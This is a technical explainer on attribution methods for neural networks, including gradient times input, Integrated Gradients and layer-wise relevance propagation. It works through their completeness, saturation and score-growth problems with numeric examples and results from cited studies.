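The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input attributes nothing to x, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. The linearisation error is therefore the entire output. The formula that includes biases attributes the whole output of 1 to the bias outside the ReLU, so the attributions sum correctly but x's attribution is still 0.

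Gradient times input can also overstate a contribution. For S(x) = ReLU(x − 1) at x = 2, the gradient is 1, so gradient times input is 2, twice the actual output. This happens because the output stays at 0 until x reaches 1.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the image (α = 1):

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

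For the saturating network with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by the change in input, 2, gives the correct contribution of 1.

The attributions always sum to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂S/∂xᵢ as α increases. Integrating this rate over the path gives the total change in the output, and integrating each input's term separately gives that input's attribution. The method uses an exact gradient at every point, so no layer's backward step introduces an approximation.

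A program can't evaluate the gradient at every point, so it replaces the integral with a Riemann sum. It computes the gradient at m evenly spaced points, α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, and averages them. For the same example, the results are:

| Steps | Points where the gradient is 1 | Attribution | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 12 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

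With one step and a baseline of zero, the method is gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend comparing the sum with the change in output and adding steps if the two are not close.

### How far trained classifiers saturate

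A year earlier, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, tested whether saturation occurs in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier also known as Inception. They scaled the pixel values of 30 random ImageNet images from zero to full intensity. The probability of the top class levelled off for all 30, in most cases at about 20% intensity. The logits and the activations of intermediate layers levelled off too, so the softmax was not the only cause.

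A map of the gradients for one photograph of a camera shows the effect. Most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out these areas, the probability of "reflex camera" rose slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so the network could classify the image without them. Most of the large gradients in the altered image were still outside the camera.

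In 82 of 100 images with boxes drawn around the objects, Integrated Gradients placed a larger share of the attribution inside the box than the gradient did. The average gain was only 8.4 percentage points.

These curves show how the output changes as the whole image dims. A good classifier should recognise a photograph at reduced brightness, so some flattening along this path is desirable. The output might not be as flat if the object gradually disappeared while the background stayed the same.

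In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found that averaging along the path does not remove the influence of the saturated region. They split each path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise and computed attributions for each part separately. The table gives averages for ImageNet images, with 200 steps per path.

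| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the split (0 = baseline, 1 = image) | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Length of the saturated part's attribution, relative to the unsaturated part's | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Cosine similarity of the two parts | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, unsaturated part only | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Faithfulness, whole path | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
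| Faithfulness, saturated part only | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |

The saturated part is defined so that its scores sum to only 10% of the change in the logit, but its vector of scores is about twice as long as the other part's. This is possible because positive and negative scores cancel. For example, 5 and −4.9 are both large but sum to 0.1. The individual gradients in the saturated region are smaller, but they accumulate because the region covers most of the path.

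The cosine similarity would be 1 if the two parts had the same pattern and 0 if they were unrelated. The values are low, so the saturated part substantially changes the map. It also makes the map score worse on faithfulness, which is measured by removing pixels once from highest to lowest score and once from lowest to highest, then taking the area between the two output curves. Miglani and colleagues therefore suggest also computing attributions from the unsaturated part alone. These attributions were also more stable under small changes to the image.

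The faithfulness test may favour the unsaturated part somewhat. It removes pixels by setting them to zero, which moves the image towards the baseline, where that part's gradients were computed. VGG-19, the shallowest of the three networks, saturated latest, but the architectures differ in too many ways to attribute this to depth.

### Error measured at different layers

If errors accumulate over layers, attributing the output to a late layer should give a smaller error than attributing it to an early one. Cui and Fan (2026) tested this in a preprint, *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, on a VGG network with 5,000 ImageNet images. They treated the activations at the end of each stage as the input to the rest of the network. The error is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the output to be explained.

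The comparison covered three methods. LayerCAM multiplies activations by gradients but keeps only the positive gradients. A modified version also keeps the negative gradients, which makes it gradient times activation. The third method is Integrated Gradients with 256 steps, applied to the stage's activations.

| Stage | LayerCAM, positive gradients only | Gradient times activation | Integrated Gradients, 256 steps |
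|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 287.7 | 9.28 | 0.184 |
| 2 | 164.1 | 8.11 | 0.103 |
| 3 | 91.1 | 7.32 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 45.2 | 5.97 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 17.1 | 0.87 | 0.134 |

An error of 9 is considerable, given that VGG-16 gave Grabska-Barwińska's gazelle a logit of 23.7. In the first two columns, the error falls at every stage towards the output. With Integrated Gradients, it falls as far as stage 4 and then rises, which Cui and Fan don't explain. They say the error generally falls because the part of the network between the chosen layer and the output becomes less nonlinear as it gets shorter.

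The single-step errors seem to grow unevenly rather than by a fixed percentage at every layer. Moving back from stage 5 to stage 4 multiplies the error by almost 7, but going from stage 4 to stage 1 raises it by only about 50%. In a ReLU network, this error consists of bias terms from the later layers, which can partly cancel each other. The first column grows more steadily because discarding the negative terms removes this cancellation. At stage 1, the positive terms alone exceed the output by nearly 288.

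The columns are not strictly comparable because the methods use different baselines, which lead to different totals. Gradient times activation implicitly uses zero activations, whereas Cui and Fan's version of Integrated Gradients uses the activations that a black image produces. Cui and Fan acknowledge the problem and consider the lack of a definite baseline image a weakness of the single-step methods.

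A second experiment used DETR, an object detector in which a ResNet extracts features and a transformer encoder processes them before later layers predict classes and boxes. On 1,194 photographs, a single-step method applied to the ResNet features had an error of 15.85 in the class logit. Integrated Gradients had errors of 2.66 at the same features and 0.50 at the encoder's output. For the position of a box's left edge, the corresponding errors were 344.9, 95.9 and 29.3.

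Errors remained at the ResNet features even though Integrated Gradients started with 256 steps here and used 2,000 wherever the relative error exceeded 0.5. Its accuracy also required more computing time. To process all the images for the class logit, the single-step method took 3 minutes, while Integrated Gradients took 116 minutes at the ResNet features and 30 at the encoder's output.

Text models show the same tendency, though networks differ greatly. In *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) studied models that use the same encoder to turn two sentences into vectors, then compare the vectors to score the sentences' similarity. They extended Integrated Gradients to pairs of inputs, so that the attributions to pairs of words should sum to the score, and measured how far the sum was from the score at different layers and numbers of steps.

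| Model and layer | Steps | Error in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet, layer 9 | 50 | 0.005 ± 0.005 |
| S-MPNet, layer 7 | 1,000 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| S-MPNet, earlier layers | 2,500 | not yet converging |
| RoBERTa-based model, input | 2,500 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |

The RoBERTa-based model is as deep as S-MPNet, yet by 2,500 steps its errors had started to converge at every layer, including the input. The number of layers between an activation and the output is therefore not enough to predict the error. Möller and colleagues note that the sum is certain to converge with enough steps, but they could not determine how many steps the early layers of S-MPNet would need.

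### A correct total can hide a wrong division

Cui and Fan argue that the error in the sum should replace the usual ways of judging attributions. Measuring overlap with a marked object relies on the network recognising objects as people do. Tests that remove pixels do not account for how parts of the image work together. For example, a child would not exist if either parent were missing, so a removal test would give each parent all the credit.

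Both objections are reasonable, but a small error in the sum can't replace these tests. The sum is a single number, but a map of a 224 × 224 colour image divides it among 150,528 values. Giving every value an equal share of the logit would make the error zero but reveal nothing about the image.

In the earlier two-layer network without biases, the scores sum exactly to the logit of 11, but the score for x₁ is misleading. It is 6, yet setting x₁ to zero lowered the logit by only 3. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives the same scores as gradient times input, 6 and 5, because the gradient of a ReLU network without biases is constant along the line from zero to the image. For the same reason, using more integration steps would not change the scores.

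No other pair of scores would satisfy every test either, because removing the inputs separately lowers the logit by 3 and 5, but removing both lowers it by 11 rather than 8. Ancona and colleagues turn these tests into a stricter criterion, Sensitivity-n, which requires that for every set of n inputs, the attributions sum to the change in output when those inputs are set to zero. Completeness requires this only when n is the total number of inputs. No method meets the criterion for every n, so they measure how closely the sums correlate with the output changes for different values of n. On simple models, the correlation stays fairly high even for medium-sized sets of pixels.

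When inputs interact, complete attribution methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients attributes the entire output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on one at a time, gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between them is somewhat subjective.

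A method can even divide the same total differently for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues give this pair:

- A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1, and Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for each. DeepLIFT's basic rule multiplies the signal at each ReLU by the unit's change in output divided by its change in input, as in the matrices Mₖ above. In network A, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1/2 and the scores are again 1.5 and −0.5. In network B, the outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and the scores are 2 and −1. Both pairs sum to 1, so using exact ratios at every layer guarantees the total but does not determine a unique way to divide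 it between the inputs.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove a more general limit for piecewise linear functions. A map cannot in general both account for the output and depend only on the linear function that applies around the image. This is because even a linear model with D inputs has D weights and a bias, one number more than the map can hold. They illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 10 and 6 at (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), although x₁ has the larger slope at both points. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. However, the scores reasonably account for how the output rose from zero, and the function has jumps that no ReLU network could reproduce exactly.

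In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat completeness as one requirement among several and argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to choices such as the baseline and the path. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Experiments on image classifiers also show that a more complete attribution does not always give a better map. In Miglani and colleagues' study, the attribution from the unsaturated part of the path omitted 10% of the total but ranked pixels better than the complete attribution. When Grabska-Barwińska removed the biases from ResNet-50, the signed maps matched the object's position better, but maps of absolute scores hardly improved. In VGG-16, setting the biases to zero made the sum exact but had little effect on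 the maps.

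## Relevance propagation: how cancelling contributions make scores grow

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the network's output among the units of the layer below. Each unit then divides its portion, called its relevance, among its own inputs, and so on down to the pixels. Individual scores can grow enormously even when the total stays the same at every layer. They grow when a unit's positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, because the basic rule then divides by a number close to zero.

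### The propagation rules

Let aᵢ be the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ the weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer. The contribution of i to j is zᵢⱼ = aᵢ × wᵢⱼ, and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to j. The basic rule, LRP-0, divides the relevance Rⱼ in proportion to these contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

The other rules change the fraction in brackets. In the table, a plus sign means that only positive contributions are kept, and a minus sign means that only negative ones are. The last column shows the result of each rule for a unit with relevance 1 and contributions of 10 and −9.9, which sum to 0.1.

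| Rule | Fraction of Rⱼ that unit i receives | Scores in the example |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | zᵢⱼ / zⱼ | 100 and −99 |
| LRP-ε, with ε = 0.1 | zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign of zⱼ) | 50 and −49.5 |
| LRP-γ, with γ = 1 | (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γzⱼ⁺) | 1.98 and −0.98 |
| LRP-αβ, with α = 2 and β = 1 | αzᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − βzᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻ | 2 and −1 |
| LRP-αβ, with α = 1 and β = 0 | zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ | 1 and 0 |

LRP-ε makes the denominator larger, LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions, and LRP-αβ divides relevance among positive and negative contributions separately. LRP-αβ requires α − β = 1 (or α + β = 1 in papers that give β the opposite sign), and its two common settings are α2β1 and α1β0. As γ grows, LRP-γ approaches α1β0.

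In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 is the same as gradient times input. To see why, suppose that every unit j in some layer has a relevance of gⱼ × aⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient at that unit. This is true at the output, where the gradient is 1 and the relevance is the logit. If unit j is on, then aⱼ = zⱼ, so Rⱼ/zⱼ = gⱼ. If it is off, it has no relevance to pass down. LRP-0 therefore gives

Rᵢ = aᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ

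with the sum taken over the units that are on. This sum is the ordinary backward step for the gradient, so it equals gᵢ, and unit i has a relevance of gᵢ × aᵢ. Repeating the argument layer by layer extends the result to the pixels.

In the two-layer example from the first section, the hidden units have relevances of −5, 16 and 0. The first unit has contributions of 6 and −1, so it passes down −6 and 1. The second has contributions of 6 and 2 and passes down 12 and 4. The inputs receive 6 and 5, as they do with gradient times input.

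When a unit has a bias, the denominator can either include it or leave it out. With a bias of −2 on the second hidden unit, its activation is 6, its relevance is 12, and the logit is 7. If the denominator includes the bias, the unit still passes down 12 and 4, so the final scores match gradient times input but sum to 11 instead of 7. If the denominator leaves the bias out, the unit passes down 9 and 3, and the final scores are 3 and 4, which sum to the logit.

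### Conservation does not bound individual scores

LRP-0 conserves relevance because the fractions that unit j passes down, z₁ⱼ/zⱼ, z₂ⱼ/zⱼ and so on, sum to zⱼ/zⱼ = 1. Each unit therefore passes down what it received, so every layer has the same total and the pixel scores sum to the output. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) defines a conserving rule by this property. LRP-γ and LRP-αβ also have it, but LRP-ε does not, and in the example it passes down only half of the relevance.

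But fractions can sum to 1 without lying between 0 and 1. LRP-0 turned a relevance of 1 into 100 and −99. If the unit that received 100 has inputs that cancel in the same way, it passes down 10,000 and −9,900. The total is still correct, but the individual scores now mostly reflect how closely the contributions cancelled.

### The growth factor of one layer

Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, derived how much the scores can grow in one layer under LRP-γ. Let p be the sum of a unit's positive contributions and n the size of its negative ones. An active ReLU unit without a bias has p greater than n. The unit's denominator is (1 + γ)p − n, so it passes down these fractions of its relevance:

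- positive: (1 + γ)p / ((1 + γ)p − n)
- negative: −n / ((1 + γ)p − n)

Their absolute values sum to ((1 + γ)p + n) / ((1 + γ)p − n). Dividing through by p and writing c for n/p gives the growth factor:

1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ)

For a unit with contributions of 5 and −4, c = 4/5 = 0.8. At γ = 0, the unit passes down 5 and −4 times its relevance, so the absolute values add up to a factor of 1 + 1.6/0.2 = 9. At γ = 1, the factor falls to 1 + 1.6/1.2 ≈ 2.33.

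| Ratio c | γ = 0 | γ = 0.04 | γ = 0.3 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.85 | 2.25 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 7.67 | 4.20 | 2.33 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 40.6 | 7.39 | 2.96 |

A small γ makes the most difference where the contributions nearly cancel. For LRP-αβ, the factor is α + β for any unit with contributions of both signs, regardless of the weights. This gives 3 for α2β1 and 1 for α1β0.

### Why the product over layers is only an upper bound

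Maess and colleagues calculate an upper bound on how much the scores can grow by taking the largest c in each layer and multiplying the resulting factors. If the largest c were 0.8 in each of the 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, the bound would be 9¹³, or about 2.5 trillion, at γ = 0, and about 61,000 at γ = 1. The actual growth may be far smaller.

One reason is that c describes the worst unit in the layer, and most of the relevance may pass through other units. Another is that scores from different units can cancel when they reach the same input. Suppose two units each have a relevance of 0.5. The first has contributions of 5 from input A and −4 from input B, and the second has −4 from A and 5 from B. Under LRP-0, A receives 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and so does B. Both units have a growth factor of 9, but the scores haven't grown. If the second unit's relevance were −0.5 instead, A would receive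 4.5 and B −4.5, so the scores would grow by the full factor of 9.

Cui and Fan summed the positive part of gradient times activation in a trained VGG network. This sum is also the positive relevance under LRP-0 if the denominators include the biases. On average, it was less than 17 times as large at the end of stage 1 as at the end of stage 5, whereas a factor of 9 per layer would allow it to grow billions of times larger.

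### Stability against sensitivity to the class

Reducing growth has a cost, which Maess and colleagues measured on VGG-16 and on a small network with six convolutional layers trained on MNIST. For each image, they put the attributions for all classes into one matrix, with a column for each class, and scaled every column to sum to 1. They then computed two quantities from its singular values:

- Stability is 1 divided by the largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can lengthen a signal.
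- Sensitivity is the square root of the sum of all squared singular values. If only one singular value were above zero, the maps for all classes would have the same pattern.

Raising γ increased stability and reduced sensitivity. At γ = 0.005 the maps were noisy, and at γ = 0.3 they were smooth but hardly distinguished between classes. This trend agrees with the formula, although the experiment didn't test the factors of individual layers.

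Maess and colleagues multiply stability by sensitivity to get a combined score, which they compare with two established measures. The first tracks the output when the highest-scoring 5% of pixels are removed. The second is entropy, which is low when a few pixels have most of the attribution. The table gives the best γ by each measure, over 100 images per dataset. In VGG-16, they vary γ only in the first three stages.

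| Measure | VGG-16 | MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pixel removal | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Entropy | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On VGG-16, the best values under the different measures differ by a factor of more than seven, and the maps hardly distinguished between classes at the value that scores best under pixel removal. LRP-γ also did not clearly beat simpler methods on this network. In the removal test, where lower is better, it tied with SmoothGrad at 4.81, and Integrated Gradients scored 5.03. On MNIST, LRP-γ clearly beat SmoothGrad, scoring 3.53 against 5.10.

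Squaring the combined score gives the effective rank that Balduzzi and colleagues used to study shattering. The best median score for LRP-γ on VGG-16 was 1.24, so the effective rank was only about 1.5 for a matrix with 1,000 classes. Even at the preferred γ, a single pattern accounted for about 65% of the matrix's squared size.

### How quickly averaged LRP maps settle

Binder and colleagues also studied how growth in the scores affects the number of altered copies that SmoothGrad and similar methods need to average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, doubling the range of possible scores quadruples the number of copies that guarantees a given accuracy.

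For a network with n layers and an initial relevance of 1, they prove that under LRP-αβ the range is at most 1 when β = 0, and otherwise at most

2ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 + 2β) × (1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹

With α2β1 and ten layers, this limit is 786,432. Multiplying the growth factors above gives a tighter limit of (1 + 2β)ⁿ, which is 59,049 here. Neither limit depends on the size of the weights, whereas the corresponding limit for the gradient is proportional to the product of the layers' weight norms.

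To test this, Binder and colleagues made two separate sets of noisy copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet images, averaged the maps over each set, and measured the distance between the two averages. The table shows how many times larger the median distance was for the squared gradient than for LRP, with 100 copies per set. EfficientNet-V2-S is a convolutional network and Swin-V2-Tiny is a transformer.

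| Network | α1β0, raw maps | α2β1, raw maps | α1β0, maps scaled to length 1 | α2β1, maps scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 655 | 102 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 3,560 | 1,085 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 21,172 | 2,895 | 5.0 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the gap in the raw maps comes from the scale of the scores, which a heatmap removes. The theory covers only the raw maps. After scaling, α1β0 still settled faster than the gradient, but α2β1 was only slightly better than the gradient on ResNet-50, and slightly worse with 25 copies and changes of colour and brightness instead of noise. Some of α1β0's lead may also come from its weak dependence on what the late layers compute, since maps that hardly change are easy to average.

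### What happened in deep networks

Early experience with the αβ rule is consistent with its growth factors. Montavon and colleagues note that α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, an eight-layer relative of AlexNet, while α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. With α2β1, scores can grow by a factor of 3 per layer, or up to 6,561-fold over CaffeNet's 8 layers and 31 billion-fold over GoogLeNet's 22. With α1β0, they can't grow at all. This comparison is only suggestive because the two networks differ in more than depth.

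Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, report a more drastic failure, in which LRP-ε scores overflowed on ResNet-50. They attribute the overflow to repeated division by small values and could prevent it only by setting ε above 1, which gave poor maps. LRP-γ also gave very poor maps on this network. In principle, scores that grew by a factor of 9 at every layer would exceed the single-precision limit after 41 layers, and scores that grew by a factor of 199 would do so after 17.

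But LRP-ε doesn't have to overflow on ResNet-50. With a small ε and the biases in the denominators, it nearly equals gradient times input, which Binder and colleagues computed on the same architecture for 1,000 images. Nyiri and Gibaru's formula may be part of the problem, because it adds ε whatever the sign of the sum. If the contributions sum to −0.0099 and ε is 0.01, the denominator becomes 0.0001, which is much closer to zero than the original sum. In a plain ReLU network, a unit with a negative sum is off and has no relevance, but in ResNet-50 the last convolution of a block can have a negative output and still receive relevance, because the ReLU comes after the skip connection is added.

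Nyiri and Gibaru propose a rule, R-LRP, that avoids the division. It multiplies a unit's relevance by each contribution and divides only by the number of inputs. In their experiments, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 classified more images correctly using R-LRP's highest-scoring pixels than using those of the other LRP rules tested.

However, dividing by zⱼ cancels the activation that Rⱼ already contains. Without the division, strongly active units count more than their effect on the output justifies. In the two-layer example without biases, R-LRP gives scores in the ratio 66 to 37 instead of 6 to 5. Nyiri and Gibaru say that R-LRP conserves relevance up to a constant factor, but any map whose scores don't sum to zero can be rescaled to match the output.

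A more common solution is to use different rules at different depths. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, describe a composite that had become standard practice:

1. In the fully connected layers near the output, use LRP-0 or LRP-ε with a small ε, which keep the differences between classes.
2. In the convolutional layers, use LRP-αβ, usually with α1β0 or α2β1.
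3. In the first layer or first few layers, divide each unit's relevance equally among its inputs. This spreads the relevance over the unit's receptive field and ignores the fine detail of the first filters.

This may work because it limits score growth to the fully connected layers. VGG-16 has only 3 of them, so a factor of 9 in each allows at most 729-fold growth if the 13 convolutional layers use α1β0. Using LRP-0 in all 16 layers would allow 9¹⁶-fold growth, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵.

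Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested the composite on VGG-16 with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and on CaffeNet with about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC, whose images can show several kinds of object. They measured the share of positive relevance inside the box marked around the object, then divided it by the box's share of the image to get a second score. If 60% of the relevance falls in a box that covers 20% of the image, the second score is 3. They conclude that composites locate objects and distinguish classes better than a single rule for the whole network. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, LRP-0 and α1β0 highlighted much the same areas for both classes, while the composites highlighted different areas for each.

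This test assumes that the networks rely on the objects. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or the background with average colours, and found that the logit fell more when they covered the object. They also warn that LRP-αβ assumes positive activations. A negative logit can violate that assumption and reverse the sign of every score.

### Dividing relevance at skip connections

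At the end of a residual block, a rule must divide the relevance between the skip connection and the convolutions. LRP-0 would divide it in proportion to their values. If the skip connection carries 10 and the convolutions add −9.9, a relevance of 1 again becomes 100 for the skip connection and −99 for the convolutions.

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, divide the relevance in proportion to absolute values instead. If s is the value from the skip connection and m the value from the convolutions, the skip connection receives

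R × |s| / (|s| + |m|)

and the convolutions receive the rest. In the example, this gives 0.503 and 0.497. Neither fraction can exceed 1, and the other layers use α1β0, so the scores cannot grow. The cost is that the convolutions get positive relevance here although they lowered the sum. Otsuki and colleagues checked conservation on 100 images, and found that the scores matched the predicted probability at the input and at the first and last blocks.

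They also compared this rule with an equal split on ResNet-50, and tested giving no relevance to skip connections that carry their input unchanged. Insertion adds pixels to an empty image from the highest score to the lowest and averages the class probability, so a higher value is better. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, so a lower value is better.

| Relevance through unchanged skip connections | Division | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
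|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Equal | 0.543 | 0.033 | 0.510 |
| No | By absolute value | 0.543 | 0.033 | 0.510 |
| Yes | Equal | 0.553 | 0.036 | 0.517 |
| Yes | By absolute value | 0.563 | 0.018 | 0.545 |

The full method scored 0.545, compared with 0.371 for Grad-CAM and 0.011 for an ordinary version of LRP. But splitting relevance by absolute value instead of equally accounts for only 0.028 of the full method's score. A bigger gain came from rounding the scores to a few levels in a final step, which Otsuki and colleagues added because the attribution was concentrated in irrelevant regions. In the version that passes no relevance through unchanged skip connections, rounding raised the score from 0.376, about the same as Grad-CAM, to 0.510. Rounding adds no information about which pixels matter, so the gain may partly reflect how the test orders pixels with equal scores.

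Batch normalisation also needs a rule. Otsuki and colleagues pass relevance through it unchanged, while Binder and colleagues first merge its fixed factor and shift into a neighbouring layer. The difference matters for rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately. Suppose a convolution has contributions of 3 and −1, and the normalisation multiplies their sum by −2 and adds 6. The result is −6 + 2 + 6 = 2, so the first input lowered it and the second raised it. Applying α1β0 to the convolution after passing relevance through unchanged credits only the first input, whereas applying it to the merged layer credits only the second.

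### Layers that ignore the scale of their input

Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, causes a different problem. It subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. Unlike batch normalisation in a trained network, it calculates both from the input being classified. Doubling all the activations therefore leaves its output almost unchanged, with a slight difference due to a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

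If f(kx) = f(x) for every positive k, then gradient times input sums to zero. Changing k does not change the output, so the derivative with respect to k is zero. By the chain rule, this derivative at k = 1 is Σ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the sum of gradient times input.

For example, the activations 1, 1, 3 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so layer normalisation turns them into −1, −1, 1 and 1. The table gives attributions for the last output, first with the true gradient and then with the standard deviation treated as a constant.

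| Input | True gradient | Gradient times input | Gradient, constant denominator | Gradient times input, constant denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Sum | | 0 | | 1 |

The true gradient through a normalization layer correctly describes the effect of small changes, but the scores computed from it account for none of the output. A single such layer causes this if the rest of the network depends only on its output. Gradient times activation then sums to zero just before the layer, however large the logit. Treating the layer's denominator as constant restores the correct total.

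*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) uses the constant denominator as one of several corrections to the backward pass of transformers, leaving the forward pass unchanged. It also treats attention weights as constants, so the gradient passes only through the values they multiply. Where a network multiplies two branches, LibraGrad halves the gradient in each, because otherwise the product would count twice. For example, the gradient times input of x × x is 2x².

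The gap between the sum of the scores and the output averaged 8.3 for gradient times input across seven transformers. For scores that also include the bias terms, LibraGrad reduced the average gap from 11.0 to 0.0. Two versions of LRP designed for transformers had average gaps of 13.6 and 216.1, so not every method called LRP satisfies conservation.

Integrated Gradients with 50 steps and a baseline of zero still had a gap of 6.2, and Mehri and colleagues prove that a fixed number of steps cannot avoid this. For example, if a function's output does not depend on the scale of its input, the output is constant along the line from zero to the input, except for a jump at the start. Evenly spaced steps miss the jump, so the scores sum to zero.

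Mehri and colleagues tested which corrections matter by leaving out one at a time on a transformer called EVA2-S. The attribution method sums gradient times activation over all layers and adds the bias terms. The deletion test removes image regions in order of their attribution scores, and the other test measures overlap with the marked object. Higher values are better in both tests.

| Component left out | Deletion test | Overlap with the object |
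|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| Layer normalisation | 49.9 | 72.1 |
| Attention | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| Layer normalisation and attention | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Product of two branches | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Activation function | 71.6 | 79.3 |
| Bias terms | 71.5 | 79.2 |
| All corrections | 48.0 | 51.5 |

Mehri and colleagues conclude that layer normalisation is the most important factor. The deletion test supports this, but in the overlap test the corrections for attention and for products matter about as much. The corrections also interact. In the deletion test, leaving out the corrections for both layer normalisation and attention did less harm than leaving out the one for layer normalisation alone, so the harm from leaving out a single correction does not measure its separate effect.

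In convolutional ReLU networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, gradient times input and the bias terms already add up to the output, so these networks don't have the failure that LibraGrad corrects.

### What justifies a rule?

We cannot choose between these rules, or between ways of treating products in LibraGrad, by checking that the total is correct. Mehri and colleagues prove that any two factors that sum to 1 restore the total, so giving each branch half is only one option.

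Deep Taylor decomposition is an attempt to derive rules from a mathematical principle, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues call it the foundation of LRP. It explains a unit's output by comparing the inputs with a root point, where the output is zero. The unit is linear between the root point and the inputs, so its output equals the sum of each input's change from the root point times that input's weight.

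Different root points give different rules. For the unit with contributions of 10 and −9.9 and an output of 0.1, setting both inputs to zero gives scores of 10 and −9.9, as LRP-0 does. Lowering only the first input until its contribution is 9.9 also brings the output to zero, but the first input then receives the whole 0.1, as with α1β0. In general, α1β0 shrinks all inputs with positive weights by the same fraction, zⱼ/zⱼ⁺, which brings the output to zero. An input with a contribution of zᵢⱼ⁺ then receives zⱼ × zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺.

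This works for a single unit. Extending it through the network requires expanding each unit's relevance in the same way, under the assumption that this relevance is the unit's activation times a factor that stays constant when the inputs change.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) examined this step in *A Rigorous Study of the Deep Taylor Decomposition* and found a dilemma. The relevance of an input is its distance from the root point times a slope, and the next step down uses the derivative of this product. If the root point stays fixed when the input changes slightly, the derivative is just the slope, and the procedure reduces to gradient times input. If the root point moves with the input, as it does for α1β0, the derivative has an extra term that depends on how the root point moves. Since the user chooses the root point, a suitable choice can justify any explanation.

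They also tested whether the root points lie in the same linear region as the input, meaning that the same ReLUs are on. The expansion is exact only if the root points lie in that region, and in the experiments they did not.

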